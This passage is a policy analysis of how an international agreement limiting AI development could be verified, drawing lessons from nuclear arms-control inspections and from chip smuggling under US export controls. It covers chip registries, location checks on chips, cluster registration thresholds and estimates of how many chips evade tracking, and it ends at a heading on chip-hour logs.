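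New START, the last of these treaties, was in force from 2011 to February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 on-site inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On a visit to a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. If Russia had overloaded one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding one within a year, and 20 checks an 88% chance within two. If it had overloaded only one in a hundred, the chance in the first year would have been about 10%, but so few violations would have added only a handful of warheads to the 1,550. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons.

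Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's whole transparency process, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. American officials could no longer certify that Russia was complying, but they thought that if it was exceeding the treaty's limits, the excess was small.

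The INF Treaty ended worse. Its inspections expired in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were eliminated, which The Foreign Service Journal (2020) said left it "vulnerable to violation". The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a new missile of the banned type, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. If the accusation was true, US intelligence services detected the violation without inspectors, but years of complaints failed to persuade Russia to give up the missile.

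### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments don't demand inspections everywhere, even though missing a violation can do so much harm. Inspectors looking for a forbidden weapon will also see other things that may help their own side in a war, so a state has to be open enough to reassure its rival without becoming easier to attack.

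In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. How closely it must watch depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If one ignores the cost of arming and treats future gains as equal to present ones, the condition for compliance is

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects it in that period, and G is what success is worth. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheater loses either when the program is discovered or when it succeeds and everyone can see the result. If success is worth eight times as much as the agreement, a program with a 2% chance of succeeding in each period requires a detection chance of 14%. At 5% the requirement rises to 37%, and at 10% it rises to 78%. A faster program therefore needs much closer watching, even if the prize is the same.

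Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave away no secrets, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always be enough. But inspections can reveal secrets, and above a certain level of access, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement, so the other state refuses. An agreement is possible only when the level of access needed for reassurance is below the level that becomes dangerous. In this account, verification has a threshold, but it may be low.

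Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The powers failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain refused to let inspectors in, partly because they would have seen how few weapons it had.

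Iraq after 1991 is a case in which a false alarm led to war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons work and protected his life. He had reason to worry, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had reportedly used inspection teams as cover. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

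Better equipment can sometimes limit the secrets that inspections reveal. The INF negotiators settled on a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. AI verification needs something similar for chips. Baker is fairly hopeful, noting that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data center. Daley is more worried, because better AI tools for analysing inspection data will catch more cheating but also extract more secrets.

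The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how strict the rule is, but a stricter rule can require either more or less. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. Nitze, however, said that a cap on long-range missiles required more intrusive inspections than the INF ban. Any missile seen under a ban is a violation, whereas checking a cap requires counting them all. A halt to AI training would make violations both easier to recognise and more dangerous to miss than under a cap.

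### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Partial verification might work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. One reason is that AI is dual-use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for arms control, because states want to restrain a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits. Nuclear reactors are dual-use too, but inspectors can weigh plutonium. An AI chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, which makes it more like the interwar aircraft factory than the battleship. Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles also doesn't apply to AI, because a missile force has to test and train outdoors, while a developer can train and test a model in the building that houses the chips.

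AI thresholds would also become outdated faster than nuclear ones. The IAEA used the same significant quantities in 2022 as in 2001, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics. The equivalent amount of compute for AI shrinks as algorithms improve, so an inspection schedule that gave enough warning one year could be too slow the next.

The comparison between arms control and AI is weakest on what a cheater could gain. New START could tolerate small violations because each side had more than a thousand warheads, and a few dozen extra would not have let either escape retaliation. Daley points out that some arms control agreements depend on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might not produce that acceptance if the winner could keep a lasting monopoly. A country that expected to win would then have little reason to accept any monitoring.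 Daley thinks limited monitoring is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to last.

Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it the legal powers to close its gaps quickly. Speed is an important part of this advice. Six years passed between the Gulf War and the Additional Protocol, and if the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase about 1,300-fold in that time.

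## Chip registries and the chips they miss

An agreement that starts with gaps and closes them later, as Baker recommends, still needs an initial list of chips. To keep a registry, officials count the chips that exist on the first day, add the ones that factories produce, subtract the ones that owners destroy, and occasionally check that the chips are in their listed locations. The opening count happens only once, but officials can make new mistakes every year as they update the list.

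Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend prioritizing chip tracking over searches for secret data centers. A hidden data center may be hard to detect, developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, and advanced chips all come through a narrow supply chain. Public data support this advice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 AI supercomputers identified from public information and estimates that these are only 10–20% of those in existence. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, found that public information links about 78% of AI chips to an owner, though knowing the owner doesn't reveal where the chips are.

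### Counting the chips that already exist

Sales records are the natural place to start, but outsiders need some guesswork to estimate the number of chips from them. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. The result depends heavily on those prices. If a model brought in $10 billion, Nvidia sold 400,000 chips at $25,000 each but only about 333,000 at $30,000. One check on the result is Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation.

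Simple bookkeeping errors can also distort a chip count. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. An error of that size in an official count could hide an entire covert project.

Governments would have better data, because they could order manufacturers to provide invoices and serial numbers. But an invoice names the first buyer, who often isn't the user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. Smugglers exploit these transfers, and honest companies also lose track of hardware.

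Even the total amount of compute in China is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways to estimate it. One adds up every chip that Chinese buyers obtained, and the other works out how much compute the country's AI models must need. If the second estimate were well above the first, the first would be missing some chips, but the comparison wouldn't show where they were.

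Site visits and electricity data can catch some of the chips that sales records miss. Suppose sales records lead inspectors to 90% of a country's chips, and other searches find 85% of the remainder. Only 1.5% of the country's chips would still be missing. This assumes that chips missing from the sales records are no harder to find by other means than the rest, but a government that wants to keep some back will pick the ones it can hide from both. It may also have months or years to prepare while the deal is negotiated. Once the count is over, the error can only shrink, since missing chips may turn up in a repair shop or a resale, or an employee may report them.

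### Keeping the list accurate

Inspectors also have to recognise each chip the next time they visit. They can record its serial number or attach a seal, and newer chips can carry a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version, in which inspectors count the chips in a data center and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Some chips will get the wrong label, and an operator might substitute a broken chip for a working one.

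Repeat visits limit errors in the registry. If inspectors pick 300 chips from it at random and find every one in place, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the listed chips are missing. In a data center with 100,000 chips, 1% is still 1,000 chips. To lower that limit to 100, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips.

Both of the strictest proposals would then move chips into fewer places. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls the destinations "whitesites", licensed data centers that the other country's auditors may inspect. Some chips will go missing on the way, but officials can count each shipment when it leaves and when it arrives, so they'd notice a loss within days. It's also a one-time risk. After the move, a large group of AI chips anywhere else is a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove what the chips were computing.

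New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Under the deal Alexander describes, the two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. The auditors would have to count rejects as well as finished chips, since a working chip recorded as scrap would never reach the registry. They would then compare the factory's count with what arrives at the server manufacturer and the data center. A near-complete count of new chips is plausible, but any weakness in the procedure affects every batch.

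Chips already on the registry can also drop off it. Owners send them for repair, sell them or throw them away, and each event needs an entry. Suppose a registry covers 22 million chips, owners retire 5% of them a year, and 2% of the retired chips keep working somewhere else. The registry would lose 22,000 more chips each year. Officials could prevent most of these losses by watching retired chips being destroyed and by refusing to replace a faulty chip until they had received it.

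Resale is harder to control because each new owner has to take over the duty to report. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, discusses American export controls and recommends giving that duty to a single body, which would know each chip's intended location however often it changed hands. For an international system, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes a non-profit that would keep a register of chips and their owners.

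The effect of these repeated losses depends on how fast the world makes new chips. The table starts with a stock of 22 million H100e, of which the opening count misses 330,000, and assumes that the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year.

| Years since the count | World stock (H100e) | Missing if every new chip is registered | Missing if 0.1% of new chips escape | Missing if 1% of new chips escape |
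|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 million | 330,000 (1.5%) | 330,000 (1.5%) | 330,000 (1.5%) |
| 1 | 73 million | 330,000 (0.45%) | 381,000 (0.52%) | 836,000 (1.15%) |
| 2 | 240 million | 330,000 (0.14%) | 548,000 (0.23%) | 2.5 million (1.05%) |
| 3 | 791 million | 330,000 (0.04%) | 1.1 million (0.14%) | 8.0 million (1.01%) |

If only one new chip in a thousand goes unregistered, chip coverage rises from 98.5% to 99.86% in three years, while the stock of unregistered chips more than triples. A government that looked only at the percentage would think the registry was improving. An agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the growth of the unregistered stock.

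The table doesn't account for chips wearing out. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year and their owner couldn't replace them, 330,000 would shrink to about 195,000 in five years. The chips that still worked would be as fast as before, and better algorithms would let their owner do more with them.

### The 98.5% estimate

In the supporting analysis for its scenario *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are hard to hide because they are in giant data centers that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

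Nobody has attempted such a search, and the estimate comes from people who want the deal to happen. Still, 98.5% seems reachable for governments that can demand company records. Public information alone links 78% of the chips to an owner. In Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips, investigators would have to find another 4.2 million to reach 98.5%, leaving about 300,000 unfound. The last few hundred thousand would be the hardest to find, because they'd include any chips a government had deliberately hidden.

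The number of chips in the remaining 1.5% depends on the size of a country's stock. For a country with 33 million H100e, it is roughly 500,000, enough for a sizeable covert project. But 33 million is a lot for one country, since world sales totaled only about 20 million by the end of 2025. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the world total would have passed 33 million around the middle of 2026 and would reach 66 million by the end of the year, when a country with 33 million would own half of it. The United States could plausibly have that many by now. China has much less compute, and if its stock were 5 million, 1.5% would be 75,000.

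The date of the deal matters just as much. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two countries reach agreement in 2029. If the worldwide stock of chips kept growing at the same rate until the end of 2028, it would reach about 720 million H100e, and 1.5% of that is nearly 11 million. By then, investigators might be able to find a larger share of the stock if most new chips went into very large data centers, or a smaller share if governments had spent the intervening years preparing to cheat.

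Alexander uses the 1.5% figure for both chips and computing capacity, but the two shares could differ. Older chips are slower, and they are probably harder to trace because they have had more time to change hands. If the missing chips were on average half as fast as the rest, 1.5% of chips would be about 0.75% of capacity.

### Clusters too small to register

Even a perfect registry leaves out chips that nobody has to report. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents (H100e), which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone may keep a smaller cluster without reporting it. One such cluster is harmless by the treaty's standards, but 6,250 clusters of 16 would add up to 100,000 H100e.

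Whether that matters depends on how well small clusters can work together. In distributed training, each cluster processes a different part of the data and shares its results with the others over the internet. Home and office connections are much slower than the cables inside a data center, which has made the method impractical for large models, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to improve. They warn that several data centers with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites.

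The draft treaty's definition of a cluster was meant to deal with this. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners link them to work on the same job. This already made it illegal to secretly join thousands of small clusters, but the rule was hard to enforce. An inspector who found one of the clusters would see a computer below the threshold, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

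In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced an amendment that also requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The original rule counted only speed, so an owner could put many slow chips with plenty of memory in one place without registering them. For example, the speed limit would allow an unregistered cluster of 48 chips that each have the same memory as an H100 but a third of the speed. The memory limit reduces that to 16.

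MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many separate sites. These figures are rough, because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks much larger than any yet attempted. A state could probably afford double the cost. The number of sites is a bigger obstacle, because technicians have to visit each one and any technician might reveal the project. If each site had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure would be 63% with 10,000 sites and 99% with 50,000. This assumes that the risks are independent and that inspectors who find one site can find the rest, which a careful cheater would try to prevent.

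A lower threshold would close more of the gap, but it would mean registering more people. Critics of the AI Futures Project's plan have already called its chip rules a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments have regulated products like eggs and milk in similar ways for decades. That's a fair answer for factories, but it would be less convincing if the threshold fell so far that universities and small companies had to open their server rooms to foreign inspectors.

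### Chips that report where they are

Between inspections, a registry's operators have to trust that chips haven't been moved. Location checks built into the chips could reduce the need for trust. In the most promising version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,500 kilometers each way, so the chip can't be in China.

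A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The method can confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but it can't find one that has disappeared. As a researcher told Transformer, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also explains that GPS isn't an obvious alternative, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive option in which neighbouring systems keep confirming one another's presence. Anyone moving one system would have to move the whole group, but the checks wouldn't reveal the group's location.

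CSET compared five kinds of location check on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed messages and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to see which of the two would catch more diverted chips per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections didn't beat timed messages in any scenario. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious replies, because such a reply doesn't prove that anybody has moved a chip.

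Basic location verification is close to ready in 2026. Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the company would only have to update the chips' built-in software. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up such a scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and the shortcomings significant, and it recommends a testing period before regulators require any one method. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks, but it was still a proposal in late October.

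The main technical weakness is that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place, so the chip would appear to be where it should be, wherever it actually was. Scher and Thiergart think chips will need better protection against tampering before states can rely on their replies. Export officials may be satisfied with a check that makes smuggling more expensive and catches careless offenders, but an arms control inspector has to assume that the opponent is a government with its own chip engineers.

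Neither the registry nor a location check shows what a chip is computing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify.

Location checks would soon cover most of the world's computing capacity even if only chips made after the agreement had them. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, new chips would make up 70% of it after one year and 91% after two. The checks would help keep the leak of new chips low, which matters most over time. They would also produce false alarms. If 50 million chips had the feature and one in a thousand failed to respond on a given day because of a power cut or network fault, officials would have to account for 50,000 chips.

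The chips that the opening count missed would be unaffected. A software update could add the feature to many older chips, but an owner who is hiding chips has no reason to install it.

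## Export controls and what smuggling shows about leaks

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China despite strong demand for them. No treaty registry has been tested against that kind of demand, so the US controls are the best available evidence of how much gets through a partly enforced regime.

### How the controls work and how chips get around them

The Commerce Department requires a license to sell chips to China that exceed set performance limits. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under those limits. The first rules covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. A year later, Commerce changed the rules to cover those chips too. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. In April 2025 Washington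 required a license for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports itself. In December 2025 Washington also allowed licensed sales of the H200, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. Its agents request sales records and make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that the stated buyer has the chips. Sellers are supposed to vet their own customers.

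Most known smuggling starts with a sale that looks legitimate. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers, apparently for its own data center, and then sends them to China through brokers. The seller's records stop at the intermediary company. Grunewald points out that in most cases a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear use for, and gets them anyway.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting time on them in foreign data centers, which was generally legal. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented compute was equivalent to about 1 million H100 chips, more than twice its estimate for smuggling, so renting was the biggest leak.

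### How many chips got through

The most thorough count is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based this figure on two separate estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion) and one of chips appearing on the Chinese market (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

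The diversion estimate starts with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). Epoch AI reduces the total because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result to account for undiscovered smuggling.

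That last step matters most. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have uncovered about 25% of diverted compute. The main text gives a 90% range of 10–80% for this detection rate, while a footnote gives 10–60%. The median estimate for diversion is 530,000 H100e. A quarter of that is roughly 130,000, so Epoch AI in effect counts a little under half of the alleged 282,000. Starting from 130,000, a detection rate of 10% would imply 1.3 million smuggled H100e, 60% would imply about 220,000, and 80% about 160,000. The mismatch between text and footnote therefore affects the low end of the estimate much more than the middle.

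Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling gets caught. Epoch AI assumed 25% in its model, basing the figure partly on tax evasion, where about 25% comes to light, and corporate fraud, where 33% does. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the study as evidence that a quarter of chip smuggling gets caught.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by how much each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors sold 1,500 each, for example, they would move 112,500 chips. But some buyers arrange their own imports. If vendors and brokers handled 82% of the trade (the median assumption), the total would be about 137,000 chips. The median resale estimate over both years is 700,000 H100e.

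Epoch AI handled the many uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of totals gives the interval. Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both estimates use several of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

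Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covers only 2024 and gives a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 H100e.

| Median estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (taken from CNAS) | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
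| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Most of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were the newest and fastest models. The estimates also change a lot with the news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000, after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

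Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap that large in one country's trade makes a total of several hundred thousand H100e more plausible. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, saying that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, and more in H100e if many were newer and more efficient.

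The largest disputed case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found only 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the rest in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald notes that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If all of Megaspeed's chips were in Southeast Asia, the total across alleged smuggling cases would fall from 282,000 H100e to 171,000. In December 2026, Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof of smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

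### Three percent or a third

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's. Someone defending the controls would naturally quote the first figure. ChinaTalk's breakdown of the Chinese stock lets us compare the smuggled compute with other totals. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e.

| Smuggled compute as a share of | Size of the whole (H100e) | Share |
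|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | 20 million | 2% |
| Compute Chinese companies own or rent | 2.8 million | 16% |
| Compute located in China | 1.8 million | 25% |
| Foreign-made compute located in China | 0.9 million | 50% |

The smuggled chips' share of the world total indicates how hard the leak would be for chip makers and customs officers to notice, and their share of the Chinese total indicates how much smuggling helped the country the controls were aimed at. The absolute number matters more for a treaty verifier, because it determines whether the chips would be enough for a dangerous project. Smugglers delivered enough for six projects that each need 100,000 H100e, but not enough for one that needs 1 million. The chips also went to many competing buyers, so a government that wanted them for a single project would first have to collect them.

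The yearly rate is more worrying. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold to 20 million H100e during 2025, about 14 million of those were new, and the 480,000 smuggled that year were 3.4% of them. In the earlier projection, a registry that lost 1% of new chips was missing 8 million H100e after three years. At 3.4%, it would be missing more than 26 million. Smuggling might not keep up with production, since brokers and buyers have limits. Still, to lose only one new chip in a thousand, a treaty would have to do more than thirty times better than American export enforcement did in 2025.

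### What the controls achieved anyway

Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the list price. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million works out at $50,000 each, about double the list price implied by other cases. At double the price, a lab would get half as much compute for its money. But CNAS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

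The performance limits also reduced the computing power that Chinese buyers got for their money when they bought legally. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 restriction and got about 220,000 H100e. At $25,000 a chip, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. The difference of 500,000 H100e is somewhat less than Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power, so on this comparison smuggling more than made up for the loss. But without controls Chinese companies would probably have spent much more on Nvidia's best chips, and nobody knows how much more. The H100e figure also understates how well the H20 runs finished models.

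China still has far less compute than the United States. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects that American compute in 2027 will be six times what Chinese firms can use. The ratio would be twelve if Washington cracked down on smuggling and foreign rentals and also stopped licensing H200s, so those three channels would supply about half of Chinese firms' compute. Controls aren't the only reason for the sixfold gap, since American cloud companies also spend heavily on data centers.

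Some of the gap comes from separate controls on the machines that make chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. They think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The most advanced chipmaking machines are harder to smuggle and use in secret than servers because they are much bigger, there are far fewer of them, and they need regular servicing. In Rhodium Group's projections, even with strict enforcement, the ratio for 2030 is 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and only 5 if it grows quickly.

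Export controls seem to delay Chinese AI models by less than the difference in hardware would suggest. If training runs double in size every six months, a country with a sixth of the compute should be about 15 months behind. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Export controls are one of several causes of that delay, along with a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers seem to be doing better than their compute would predict, perhaps because they concentrate their chips in a few labs or learn from American models.

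Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other critics argue that controls backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry. The reopening of H200 sales was a partial test of this argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that renewed sales helped Chinese AI companies in the short term but did not appear to change Beijing's drive for self-reliance in chips.

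### Catching smugglers after the chips have gone

Officials intercept a shipment when they stop it before it reaches the buyer. Detection can come much later and is usually easier because, as Epoch AI explains, catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The assumed 25% is a detection rate. The estimate doesn't include the share of chips intercepted, because the list of cases leaves out diversions known to have failed.

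The Supermicro case shows how long a smuggling scheme can run before anyone is charged. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges. Servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 alone. A contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, while the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

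Inspections took place during the scheme and, if the indictment is right, they failed. Prosecutors say that in August 2025 the organisers showed inspectors nonworking dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers on that occasion. A count cannot detect this kind of substitution unless someone also checks that the servers contain working chips.

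BIS has had little money for enforcing export controls. CNAS put the agency's annual budget at $191 million in June 2025, when the White House was requesting an increase to $313 million. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth thirteen times BIS's annual budget. CNAS estimated that smugglers' profits from three earlier cases were more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year.

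Enforcement also faced obstacles other than money. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, but put it on the trade blacklist only in November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch, and had stalled the blacklisting for months. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say instead that the investigation was handed to criminal investigators. They add that the Trump administration has charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations.

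Enforcement became stricter that month. The new Commerce rule restricts foreign data centers and requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. The committee also authorized a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Congress was then still considering further controls, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including a bill on remote access.

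### How far the lesson carries over to a treaty

The American controls operate without any help from China. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal there, and in 2024 the CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Under a treaty, Chinese police could question those sellers and get their customer lists, and inspectors could visit the buyers. That should make smuggling by private companies much easier to suppress than it is now.

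That advantage disappears if the Chinese government itself is cheating. It could warn the sellers, collect their chips and deny that they exist. It would also be better at fooling inspectors than a few employees with dummy servers. A treaty would still give foreign inspectors rights that American officials lack today. But the export-control record is weak evidence of how well those inspectors would do against a state, because most known cases involve private companies and brokers.

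A treaty would also change the demand for smuggled chips. After the US cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall once the restriction was lifted. A treaty that let Chinese companies buy chips for licensed data centers would remove much of the ordinary commercial motive for smuggling, while a stricter treaty might strengthen it.

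Any treaty would start with smuggled chips already in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, a third of it smuggled. To account for 98.5% of that stock, investigators could miss only 30,000 H100e. Even if they found every legal chip, they would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones, for which sales records are least useful. Beijing could help by offering an amnesty to owners who came forward. Without its help, the initial count could cover far less than 98.5% of the chips in China.

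Late detection would be more useful under a treaty than it is now. Once a server has reached China, American officials can punish the smuggler but can't get the server back. Treaty inspectors who discovered an old shipment could ask where the chips are, demand to see them and treat a refusal as a warning. If a covert project bought through ten independent networks, each with a 25% chance of exposure, there would be a 94% chance that investigators eventually found at least one. The investigators would still have to trace the chips from the broker to the building that houses them. If that took 29 months, the time it took to bring charges in the Supermicro case, the warning might come after the project had finished.

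## Monitoring computation inside declared data centers

Registries and export controls deal with where chips are. At declared sites, monitoring can also establish what they are computing.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why other rules depend on such disclosures. Lifland wants AI companies to delay when AI reaches a given level of ability, which they could do by capping the compute they spend on research, seeking approval before training runs, or waiting before they use a new model internally. A company could break almost any such limit, except an order to switch its chips off, by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Even a rule about internal use, which doesn't mention compute, can be checked only by establishing that none of the company's chips are running the restricted model.

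The argument shows that these rules need monitoring, but not that the monitoring has to be complete. A company that hid 1% of its computation would break the rules but might gain very little.

### Logs of chip-hours

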